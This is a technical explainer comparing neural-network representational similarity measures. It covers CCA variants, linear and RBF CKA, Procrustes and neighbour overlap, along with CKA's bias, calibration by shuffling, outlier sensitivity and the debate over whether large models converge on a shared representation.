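Let X and Y be the representation matrices of two networks for the same N inputs, with every column centred. X has D_X neurons and Y has D_Y, where D_X is the smaller number. A weight vector w combines the neurons of the first network into one number per input, Xw, and a weight vector v does the same for the second. CCA finds the weights that make these two lists of numbers correlate as strongly as possible:

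ρ₁ = max over w and v of (Xw · Yv) / (‖Xw‖ ‖Yv‖)

The expression is again a cosine, but between vectors with one entry per input, so the two networks need not have matching neurons. CCA then looks for a second pair of weight vectors whose outputs are uncorrelated with those of the first pair, and continues until it has used all the dimensions of the smaller representation. In practice, a standard matrix decomposition finds all the pairs at once:

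1. Centre each column of X and Y.
2. Replace each matrix with an orthonormal basis for its columns, Q_X and Q_Y. The new columns are perpendicular and have norm 1, so differences in scale between directions disappear.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of Q_XᵀQ_Y, which writes the matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. The amounts of stretch are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on.
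4. Average the correlations, or their squares, to get a single score between 0 and 1.

For the rotated square, CCA pairs the original first coordinate with the rotated second coordinate. They are identical, so ρ₁ is 1. CCA then reverses the sign of the other coordinate, so ρ₂ is also 1. For the stretched square, CCA divides the long coordinate by 10 and again finds two perfect correlations. The score is 1 in both cases, and it stays at 1 under any invertible linear transformation of either network's activations.

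### What SVCCA and projection weighting change

Plain CCA counts every direction equally, even if the activations hardly vary along it. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a 50-dimensional representation and two 200-dimensional ones. Both larger representations contain those 50 dimensions, but the other 150 are noise in the first and useful in the second. CCA between the small representation and either large one gives 50 correlations of 1, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

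Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each representation to its leading principal components, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on those components and averages the correlations. In one CIFAR-10 network, restricting a layer of 512 neurons to the first 25 directions that SVCCA found gave nearly the same accuracy as using the full layer. Many of the discarded directions therefore contribute little to the output, at least in small image classifiers.

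The 99% rule is ambiguous in the paper. The main text refers to variance, which is proportional to the squared singular values, but the formula in the appendix adds up the singular values themselves. For the stretched square, the first axis has 99.01% of the variance but only 91% of the sum of singular values. The variance rule therefore drops the second axis, while the sum rule keeps it, so a published SVCCA score is hard to reproduce without knowing which rule was used.

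Morcos and colleagues propose keeping all directions but weighting them. Projection-weighted CCA replaces the plain average with

Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ, where αᵢ is proportional to Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

hᵢ is the i-th combination of neurons that CCA found in the first network, scaled to norm 1, and xⱼ is the list of neuron j's activations over all inputs. The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and a combination gets more weight if it accounts for more of the original activations. In the comparison between generalising and memorising networks, unweighted CCA showed the same broad pattern but did not show that the generalising networks became more similar in the last two layers.

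Morcos and colleagues tested these methods on artificial data with 200 neurons, replacing more and more of the signal with noise. Plain CCA increasingly underestimated the shared structure, SVCCA did better, and projection weighting did best. But the researchers made the noise smaller than the signal, which favored any method that gives more weight to high-variance directions. They defend this choice by pointing out that pruning small weights usually does little harm to real networks.

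With projection weighting, the score depends on which network provides the weights, so comparing A with B can give a different result from comparing B with A. Rotating the first network's activations can also change the score, because each weight is a sum of absolute values over neurons. Reordering the neurons can't change that sum, so Klabunde and colleagues seem to be mistaken in listing the measure as sensitive to reordering.

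### CKA is a cosine between Gram matrices

With centred columns, the Gram matrices (the tables of dot products between inputs) are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Linear CKA is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ²) √(Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²))

If we write each table as a list of N² numbers, the numerator is the dot product of the two lists and the denominator is the product of their norms. CKA is therefore the cosine between the two Gram matrices, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*. Kornblith and colleagues note that it is equivalent to Tucker's congruence coefficient, which psychologists use to compare factors.

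The first row of the original square's Gram matrix is (2, 0, 0, −2). Rotating the square doesn't change any dot product, so CKA is 1. After stretching, the first row is (101, 99, −99, −101). The dot product of the two rows is 404 and their norms are 2.83 and 200.01, which gives a cosine of 0.71. The other rows give the same value by symmetry, so CKA between the original and the stretched square is 0.71.

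Stretching almost removes the square's structure, since the inputs at (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular in the original but have a cosine of 0.98 afterwards. This change lowers CKA but leaves CCA the same. Stretching the axis a thousandfold wouldn't lower CKA much further. For D directions of equal variance, CKA approaches 1/√D as we stretch one of them without limit. That limit is 0.707 for two directions and 0.1 for a hundred.

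The numerator of CKA also equals the sum of squared dot products between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. It is therefore never negative, and we can compute it without building the Gram matrices. With 100,000 inputs and 4,096 neurons in each network, a Gram matrix has 10 billion entries, while the table of neuron pairs has about 17 million.

A nonlinear version, RBF CKA, replaces each dot product with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the Euclidean distance between the two inputs and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance and report results similar to those of linear CKA in most experiments.

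### Which directions count?

Kornblith and colleagues write CCA and CKA in terms of principal components, which makes them easy to compare. Let uᵢ be the list of the inputs' scores on the i-th principal component of X, scaled to norm 1, and let λᵢ be the squared norm of that list before scaling, which is proportional to the component's variance. Let u′ⱼ and λ′ⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Then

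mean squared CCA = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² / D_X

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢλ′ⱼ (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ λ′ⱼ²))

CCA and CKA both measure how well each component of one network's representation matches each component of the other's. CKA weights each match by the two components' variances, while CCA weights all matches equally. If the networks have equal widths, mean squared CCA equals CKA computed on whitened representations.

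To see the difference, suppose one network represents x and y and the other represents x and xy, so they have only x in common. The product xy takes the values 1, −1, −1 and 1 on the four inputs, so it is uncorrelated with both x and y. In the first row of the table, x is ten times as large as the other features. In the second row, x is the small feature.

| Activations of the two networks | Mean CCA | SVCCA (99% of variance) | Projection-weighted CCA | Linear CKA |
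|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10x, y) and (10x, xy) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.9999 |
| (x, 10y) and (x, 10xy) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |

CCA gives the same score whether the networks share their largest feature or their smallest one. CKA is close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second, because a feature with 10 times the standard deviation has 100 times the variance in each network, so a match on it counts 10,000 times as much. Two networks with a CKA close to 1 could still produce different outputs if a later layer amplifies the small feature, as in the construction by Hinostroza and colleagues.

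Linear regression falls between CCA and CKA. It predicts one network's activations from the other's and reports the share of variance explained. This score weights the components of the predicted network but not those of the predictor. Regression explains 99% of the variance for the first pair in the table and 1% for the second. Kornblith and colleagues show that projection-weighted CCA is closely related to linear regression, since squaring the dot products and correlations in projection-weighted CCA gives exactly the regression score.

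### Should a measure ignore linear transformations?

Raghu et al. and Morcos et al. want a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation, because the next layer starts with a linear map that could undo it. Kornblith et al. argue that a measure should ignore only rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale.

Their theorem shows that a measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations can fail to distinguish representations when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. If X and Y represent the same N inputs, each with N linearly independent neurons, both matrices are invertible. The matrix A = X⁻¹Y is then also invertible, and it transforms X into Y. The measure must therefore give X and Y the same score when either is compared with a third representation. If the layers have more than N neurons, the proof adds rows to make the matrices square, and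 the same argument applies.

CCA reaches this point with one fewer neuron, because centring removes a dimension. If we give the four inputs random activations on three neurons, CCA with any other network of three linearly independent neurons is almost certain to be exactly 1.

CCA scores are inflated even when the width is smaller than the number of inputs. For unrelated random representations, the expected mean squared CCA is D_Y / (N − 1), where D_Y is the width of the larger representation and N is the number of inputs. This is the expected squared projection of each direction in the smaller representation onto the larger one. With 512 neurons, it is 0.51 for 1,000 inputs and 0.05 for 10,000. With 4,096 neurons, it is still 0.41 for 10,000 inputs. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so a language model may need more inputs than this formula gives.

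Kornblith and colleagues also argue that scale matters during training. A linear model trained by gradient descent learns the high-variance directions of its input first, so stretching some directions changes what the model has learned by the time training stops. Rotating the activations makes no such difference if the initial weights have no preferred direction. This argument is less exact for transformers because they are usually trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight and therefore depends on the axes.

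Scale also seems to be consistent between networks. When Kornblith and colleagues trained two networks from different starting points, the leading principal components of their activations arranged CIFAR-10 images similarly. A measure that ignores all linear transformations discards this similarity.

There is still a good case for ignoring linear transformations. Lu and colleagues describe a 2021 proof by Roeder and colleagues that a broad class of models, including autoregressive ones, is identifiable up to a linear transformation. Two models in this class with the same outputs can therefore have representations that differ by a stretch as well as a rotation. CKA may then give a score below 1 even though the models behave identically.

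Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. Lu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Csiszárik and colleagues in which one affine layer (a linear map plus a constant) was enough to match networks with the same architecture but different initialisations. Because this layer could stretch some directions more than others, the result shows that the networks held linearly equivalent information, but not that they gave it the same relative scale.

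The theorem matters mainly when the sample is small relative to the number of neurons. It rules out CCA for a convolutional layer with more neurons than there are images, but not for a language model with 4,096 coordinates, for which a researcher can easily collect a million tokens.

A measure that ignores both rotations and the separate scale of each neuron must also ignore every other invertible linear transformation, so it can't be a compromise. This is because any invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a stretch along the axes, followed by another rotation or reflection. Klabunde and colleagues mention a narrower compromise by Godfrey and colleagues, a variant of Procrustes alignment that ignores only the transformations that ReLU units allow.

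The choice between CCA and CKA should depend on where the activations come from and what the comparison is for. The weights after an RMSNorm can compensate for rotations of the residual stream but not for uneven stretching, so CKA's invariances suit the residual stream. The hidden units of a gated MLP can each have their own scale, which favours CCA. CCA is also better for checking whether two models hold the same linearly readable information, while CKA is better for checking whether the same distinctions dominate in both.

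### Matching layers between networks

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on the plausible assumption that a layer should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another copy of the network. They trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. For every layer in one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and checked whether it was at the same depth. They repeated the test with ten transformer encoders, each with 12 sublayers, trained to translate English into German. They compared these encoders on 75,804 tokens, using activations from four places in each sublayer.

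| Measure | Convolutional network (% correct) | Transformer, after layer norm | After the gain | After attention or MLP | After adding to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
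| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA (σ = 0.4 of the median distance) | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

CKA almost always identified the right layer in the convolutional networks, while CCA and its variants generally did about as well as guessing, which would be right about 11% of the time with nine candidate layers. SVCCA did not reveal the layer structure at any variance threshold. But mean CCA did much worse than guessing, so it must have systematically scored certain wrong layers too high, probably the widest ones. If every position in the image counts as a separate neuron, the first layer has 16,384 neurons, and the formula for unrelated representations gives an expected score of 0.33 on the 50,000 training images.

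All the measures passed the transformer test, where guessing would be right about 8% of the time. Mean squared CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four places. This test had far more inputs than neurons, and all layers had the same width. Much of CCA's failure on convolutional networks may come from having too few inputs and layers of unequal width, though the two tests also differ in architecture and task. The transformer results don't support a general preference for linear CKA, even though people often cite the 99.3% as a reason to prefer CKA in general.

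Comparing representations before and after the gain in layer normalisation tests whether scale carries information. The gain multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, so CCA gives the same results before and after it. Linear CKA identified 78.6% of the sublayers before the gain and 95.6% after it. Separate training runs seem to arrive at similar scales, even though the model could compute the same function with a different split between the gain and the next weight matrix.

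CKA also detected a problem in very deep convolutional networks. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a ten-layer network to make it up to eight times as deep. Accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.8% when they doubled the depth but fell to 91.3% in the deepest version, where more than half the layers were very similar to the last one. High similarity alone would have been weak evidence that these layers were redundant, but the researchers also trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. In the deepest network, the classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through, which confirmed that the later layers weren't refining the representation.

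Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the related dataset CIFAR-100 had similar early layers, and both differed much more from untrained networks. Wider networks were also more similar to one another, as Morcos and colleagues had found with CCA. They report a correlation of −0.96 between a pair's CCA distance and its test accuracy, and suggest that this distance could predict accuracy without test data. However, their networks differed in width, and greater width may have improved both accuracy and similarity. They did at least keep the number of dimensions equal by comparing random subsets of 128 filters.

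### Similar geometry and similar computation

High scores between layers can reflect the architecture more than what the networks compute. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks. One task was to remember whether the latest non-zero value on each of three inputs was +1 or −1. All the networks did well, but SVCCA grouped them by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar results. Sometimes a trained and an untrained network of the same type were more similar than two trained networks of different types.

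The networks nevertheless solved the memory task in nearly the same way. Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for fixed points, states that a network stays in while its input is constant. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of the three remembered values. It also had unstable fixed points that routed its state from one stable point to another. The arrangement of these points and routes was very similar across architectures. A low SVCCA or CKA score between two architectures is therefore poor evidence that they use different algorithms.

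CCA and CKA cannot show whether training on two tasks would change a model's output weights in similar directions. Those changes depend on the model's errors as well as its activations, and neither method uses the errors. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that two tasks can produce the same representations while training on them changes the output weights in perpendicular directions.

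### Other measures that don't need shared coordinates

**Orthogonal Procrustes** is the alignment step in aligned cosine similarity. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, the rotation or reflection that brings XQ closest to Y is Q = UVᵀ. The remaining distance is

√(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 × the sum of the singular values of XᵀY)

where ‖X‖² is the sum of all squared entries. It is 0 for the rotated square and 18 for the stretched one, where each of the four points is 9 away from its counterpart. Much of that distance comes from the overall increase in size, so researchers often scale both matrices to norm 1 first. CKA uses the same singular values, but its numerator adds up their squares, which gives the largest ones more weight. Unlike CKA, Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so one can use it to cluster networks or place them on a map.

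**Representational similarity analysis** comes from neuroscience. For each network, it builds a table of distances between all pairs of inputs, then correlates the two tables. The result depends on the type of correlation. With Euclidean distances, the tables for the original and stretched squares have a Pearson correlation of 0.50 and a rank correlation of 0.87. Some versions instead use one minus the Pearson correlation between two inputs' activation vectors as the distance. These versions aren't invariant to rotation, because they subtract each vector's mean over neurons, which depends on the axes.

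**Nearest-neighbour overlap** only considers which inputs are close together. For each input, it finds the k nearest other inputs in each network and computes the share that appear in both lists. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations of n inputs have an expected overlap of k / (n − 1), regardless of the number of neurons. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs, chance overlap is 1%. The original and stretched squares have an overlap of 1 with k = 2, but chance alone would give 0.67 because there are only four inputs.

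This measure is often called mutual k-nearest neighbours, but Lu and colleagues use "mutual nearest neighbours" for an older method that pairs a point in one set with a point in another if each is among the other's neighbours. The older method needs distances between the two sets, so they must already share coordinates.

**Relative representations** give two networks shared coordinates. The researcher chooses some anchor inputs and replaces each activation vector with its cosines to the anchors' vectors in the same network. The third coordinate, for example, is then the cosine to the third anchor in both networks, so row-by-row cosine works again. Lu and colleagues report a 2023 finding by Moschella and colleagues that these relative angles persist across training runs even though the original coordinates change.

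With (1, 1) and (1, −1) as anchors, the input (1, 1) becomes (1, 0) in both the original and the rotated square. In the stretched square it becomes (1, 0.98), and its cosine similarity with the original (1, 0) falls to 0.71. Strong anisotropy makes all relative representations look nearly identical, so centring the activations first is safer.

The table below shows which changes to only one of the two networks leave each measure unchanged. Representational similarity analysis and nearest neighbours use Euclidean distances here. "Shift" means adding the same vector to every activation vector. The sample sizes are rough guides, and CKA's bias with few inputs needs a separate correction.

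| Measure | Ignores rotation? | Ignores overall scale? | Ignores any invertible linear map? | Ignores a shift? | Needs shared coordinates? | Needs many inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row-by-row cosine | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Aligned cosine | Yes | Yes | No | Only if centred | No, but equal widths | Yes, to fit the rotation |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Yes | Only if scaled to norm 1 | No | Only if centred | No | Yes, to fit the rotation |
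| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, far more than neurons |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same subspace | Yes | No | Yes, far more than components kept |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Not for the network that sets the weights | Yes | Not for the network that sets the weights | Yes | No | Yes, far more than neurons |
| Linear regression | Yes | Yes | Only for the predictor | Yes | No | Yes, far more than neurons in the predictor |
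| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, unless corrected for bias |
| Representational similarity analysis | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Enough for a stable correlation |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Far more than k |
| Relative representations | Yes | Yes | No | Only if centred | No, but shared anchor inputs | Enough varied anchors |

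## When does a CKA score mislead?

Besides the similarity of two networks, the number of inputs, the width of the layers and a few extreme activations can all change a CKA score. The score can be 0.8 for two unrelated networks and below 0.3 for two networks that give the same outputs.

### The score of unrelated networks

Suppose two layers of width d produce independent random activations for n inputs, and every neuron has mean 0 and variance 1. The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squared dot products between each neuron in one layer and each neuron in the other. Each dot product is a sum of n random terms with mean 0 and variance 1, so its square averages about n. There are d² pairs of neurons, so the numerator is about nd².

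The denominator compares each network with itself. A neuron's dot product with itself is about n, so these d terms contribute about n²d after squaring. The remaining pairs contribute about nd², as in the numerator. Dividing gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (n²d + nd²) = d / (n + d)

| Width of both layers | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
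| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

The agreement comes from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. In both networks, every input has a much larger dot product with itself than with any other input, so the diagonals match even if the off-diagonal entries don't.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the same derivation gives a baseline of d_eff / (n + d_eff), where d_eff is the effective dimension used earlier for the cosine. A layer with 4,096 coordinates but an effective dimension of 100 has a baseline of 0.09 with 1,000 inputs. The table is therefore a worst case, and two layers of equal width can have quite different baselines.

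The bias also hides real differences in similarity. Suppose each neuron in one network has a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart in the other, which gives a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a width of 4,096, the expected score is 0.85, barely above the 0.80 expected for unrelated networks. Gröger and colleagues prove that in this situation the score approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true similarity. The baseline correction used for the cosine, (CKA − b) / (1 − b), recovers the 0.25 here, but requires knowing the baseline b.

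### Leaving out the diagonal

The usual repair is an unbiased estimator that ignores the diagonal. Let K and L now be the two Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their i-th rows. The estimator replaces CKA's numerator with

[ Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σᵢ kᵢ)(Σᵢ lᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

The second and third terms centre the data without reintroducing the diagonal entries. Applying the same formula to K with itself and to L with itself gives the two parts of the denominator. Unrelated networks then score about 0, sometimes slightly below.

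*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 neurons. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of neurons, while the unbiased version stayed at zero. For unequal widths, the formula above becomes √(d₁d₂ / ((n + d₁)(n + d₂))), which predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71.

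Murphy and colleagues then compared two image networks with recordings of people's brains, using 720 images for fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and 1,854 for MEG, which tracks magnetic fields. Ordinary CKA rose over the layers of both networks, even after they shuffled the recordings to break the match with the images. For MEG, the shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal. Without the shuffled control, the rise would have looked like a finding about the brain. Unbiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data, slightly positive for the correctly ordered fMRI data, and zero for the correctly ordered MEG data.

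Repeating a measurement on new inputs doesn't reveal this bias. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between six image models was stable across random subsets of 10,000 images, while RBF CKA with a small bandwidth still varied slightly more with 30,000. But subsets of the same size have the same baseline, so a stable score can be consistently too high.

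The unbiased estimator also assumes independent inputs. If 1,000 tokens come from ten texts, tokens from the same text may have large dot products in both networks. The estimator keeps these products because they are off the diagonal. The score may then mostly reflect that both networks separate the ten texts.

### Shuffling the inputs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compute CKA for every pair of layers and report the highest score. With 32 layers in one network and 24 in the other, that is the highest of 768 scores. Some of these will be high by chance, and this is more likely with deeper networks because they have more pairs of layers to compare.

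Gröger and colleagues compared pairs of artificial models whose layers contained only independent noise. The highest CKA across all layer pairs was greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two. They prove that this effect grows slowly, with the expected gap between the highest and average scores rising no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of layer pairs. Going from two layers to 128 raises that bound by a factor of 2.6.

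Their remedy estimates the baseline for whatever score a study reports:

1. Compute the score, such as the maximum over all layer pairs.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, using the same order at every layer, and compute the maximum again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Pool the observed and shuffled scores and find the threshold τ that at most 5% of them exceed.
4. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

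The maximum has to be taken after each shuffle, because calibrating each layer pair separately and then choosing the best one doesn't remove the inflation from searching. For a single pair of layers, the calibrated score closely matches unbiased CKA, but shuffling also works for measures that have no unbiased version. For CKA, it takes about 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card.

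The shuffle must keep tokens from the same text together, for example by swapping whole texts of equal length. Even then, a positive calibrated score shows only that the pairing of inputs matters. If both networks strongly encode a text's language, shuffling also destroys the resulting similarity, so the calibrated score will still include it.

### Do large models converge on one representation?

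In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks are trained on different data or one is trained on images and another on text. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rose as the language models improved. Larger models also tend to be wider and deeper, so bias in the scores could by itself produce some of that rise.

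Gröger and colleagues repeated the test with 1,024 image-text pairs, 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each of the 204 model pairs, they took the best score over all layers. They then measured how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' capability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
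| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 of the pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA with 10 neighbours | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The trend weakened or disappeared for measures of the whole geometry but remained for measures of nearest neighbours. Videos paired with text showed a similar pattern. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are close together but not on the overall arrangement. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure.

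Width alone doesn't easily explain the result for unbiased CKA. Width barely raises this version's baseline score, yet its correlation with capability was still 0.65 before calibration. Calibrating the maximum over layers must have removed the rest of the trend.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the maximum score across layer pairs can itself make a trend disappear. The chance level of CKA grows with a layer's effective dimension, so the highest score after shuffling may come from different layers than the highest real score. Suppose one layer pair scores 0.5 with a chance level of 0.1, and another scores 0.42 with a chance level of 0.4. Calibrating the maximum compares 0.5 with 0.4 and gives 0.17, whereas calibrating the first pair against its own chance level gives 0.44. A larger model could therefore receive a lower calibrated score because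 one of its layers has a high effective dimension, even if its best-matching layer has improved.

For the first LLaMA family, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from properties of single models. LLaMA had only four sizes, so neither number is much evidence of a general trend. In a more informative test, they fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had. The trend in calibrated CKA then kept its sign. They conclude that convergence of the whole geometry remains an open question.

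The neighbour results also depend on how many inputs and neighbours are used. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues in which the overlap fell sharply on larger sets of inputs. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so the larger test measures much finer distinctions. The overlap stayed fairly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of inputs. A study should therefore report both the number of neighbours and the number of inputs.

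Gröger and colleagues also claim that networks agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, though their test is too weak to support this. They found that RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.1 fell to about zero after calibration. At that bandwidth, two inputs at a distance of 1 have a similarity of exp(−50), which is practically zero, so both networks' similarity tables are close to the identity matrix. This explains why the raw scores were near 1. It also means the tables contain very little information about distances, so a calibrated score near zero is likely whether or not the networks agree. With a bandwidth of 0.5, some agreement did appear.

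### A few extreme inputs

CKA multiplies and squares dot products, so one long activation vector can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. For example, if two unrelated networks process 1,000 inputs, and their activation vectors have norm 1 and an effective dimension of 100, their CKA is about 0.09. If one input's vector instead has a norm of 20 in both networks, CKA rises to about 0.90. That vector's dot product with itself is 400, which is 160,000 when squared, while all the other squared entries in either Gram matrix originally added up to about 11,000.

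The unbiased estimator handles a single outlier because it drops each input's dot product with itself. If two outliers point in the same direction within each network, their dot product with each other remains, and the unbiased score is about 0.92. Shuffling doesn't correct this score, because it separates the outliers in one network from those in the other, which lowers the baseline and makes the observed score look even more significant. First tokens with massive activations can be outliers of this kind, so if a sample includes the first token of every prompt, the score may carry little information about the other tokens.

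An outlier in only one network can lower the CKA score. If we copy a network's activations and make one of the 1,000 vectors 20 times as long, the CKA between original and copy falls from 1 to about 0.27, and the unbiased version falls to 0.78. Yet if only RMSNorm and the unembedding follow this layer, the change in length doesn't affect the network's predictions.

Davari and colleagues exploited this kind of sensitivity in work from 2022 and 2023, cited by Murphy and colleagues. Moving a subset of the inputs changed the CKA score, and targeted changes could raise or lower it almost at will without changing the network's behavior.

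Scaling every activation vector to norm 1 before computing CKA corrects the score in both worked examples. This suits the residual stream, where the network's own normalisation discards length anyway, but not the hidden units of an MLP. Scaling doesn't help when a group of inputs moves in a new direction. Recomputing the score without the most influential inputs can reveal that problem, but a researcher still has to decide whether the group is a distortion or a real part of what the network represents.

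### Large components and tests against behaviour

A few directions with high variance can dominate CKA even without outliers. Suppose a layer has 1,000 principal components and the i-th has variance 1/i. Keeping only the first ten discards 61% of the variance. The CKA between the full and the reduced representation is

√(sum of squared variances kept / sum of all squared variances) = √(1.55 / 1.64) = 0.97

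A classifier that relies on any of the 990 removed components could fail completely on the reduced version. Procrustes similarity, which gives smaller components more weight than CKA does, is 0.63 when both matrices are scaled to norm 1. Mean CCA is 1, because the smaller representation lies entirely within the larger one.

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested whether similarity measures respond, as they should, to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They deleted principal components and varied random seeds, then checked the measures against outcomes such as the accuracy of classifiers trained on the representations. Each of the popular measures had weaknesses, and the much older Procrustes distance did surprisingly well. The example above, where Procrustes fell much further than CKA, suggests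 one reason.

ReSi, a 2025 benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, continues this line of work. Gröger and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that measures with different invariances can lead to qualitatively different conclusions. They also cite a 2024 study by Soni and colleagues, in which the choice of measure strongly affected which networks seemed most similar to the brain.

Reporting Procrustes alongside CKA is an easy partial remedy. If the two disagree, smaller principal components probably account for much of the difference. Training a classifier on those components can show whether they carry useful information, but finding out whether the network uses that information requires an intervention.

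### Noise that the network ignores

Adding irrelevant activity to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers their CKA. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) encountered this problem in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, where they train a second network on the same task as the first and penalise similarity between the two so that the second finds a new solution. With CKA as the penalty, the second network could keep the original solution and reduce the penalty by adding unrelated activity in its spare dimensions.

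The derivation starts with a representation that has k dimensions, measured on P inputs. The second contains the same k dimensions, rotated, plus strong independent noise in many others. The noise makes the second Gram matrix nearly proportional to the identity, so CKA falls to at most about √(k/P), which is 0.1 for k = 10 and P = 1,000.

Neither more inputs nor the unbiased estimator solves this. Suppose the shared dimensions each have variance 1, and the noise occupies m further dimensions with variance v each. With unlimited inputs,

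CKA = 1 / √(1 + mv² / k)

For k = 10 and m = 1,000, noise with v = 0.1 lowers the score to 0.71, and noise with v = 1 lowers it to 0.10.

Qian and Pehlevan instead used linear regression to predict the first network's activity from the second's. In their derivation, this score stays at 1 however strong the noise is, while regression in the other direction falls to k/P. But the derivation assumes far more noise dimensions than inputs, and a regression with that many predictors can fit even an unrelated network perfectly, as it can any target. The regression should therefore be scored on new inputs. Overfitting was less of a concern in their experiments, where the networks had only 128 units and a typical training batch supplied 3,200 time points.

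Regression doesn't show which activity is noise. Activity that is irrelevant to one task may matter for another, in which case a lower similarity score is correct.

### Equivalent codes that differ by more than a rotation

Rotating a network's activations doesn't change the CKA score, but two networks can be equally good at a task without their activations being rotations of each other. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows this with four neurons that encode a direction on a circle and have preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or 0 if that cosine is negative.

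Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle φ leaves the code equally useful, because an adjusted linear readout can still recover the stimulus exactly. But the rotation changes the Gram matrix. The dot product between the responses to two stimuli 90 degrees apart is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0 and 0.5 when φ is 45 degrees.

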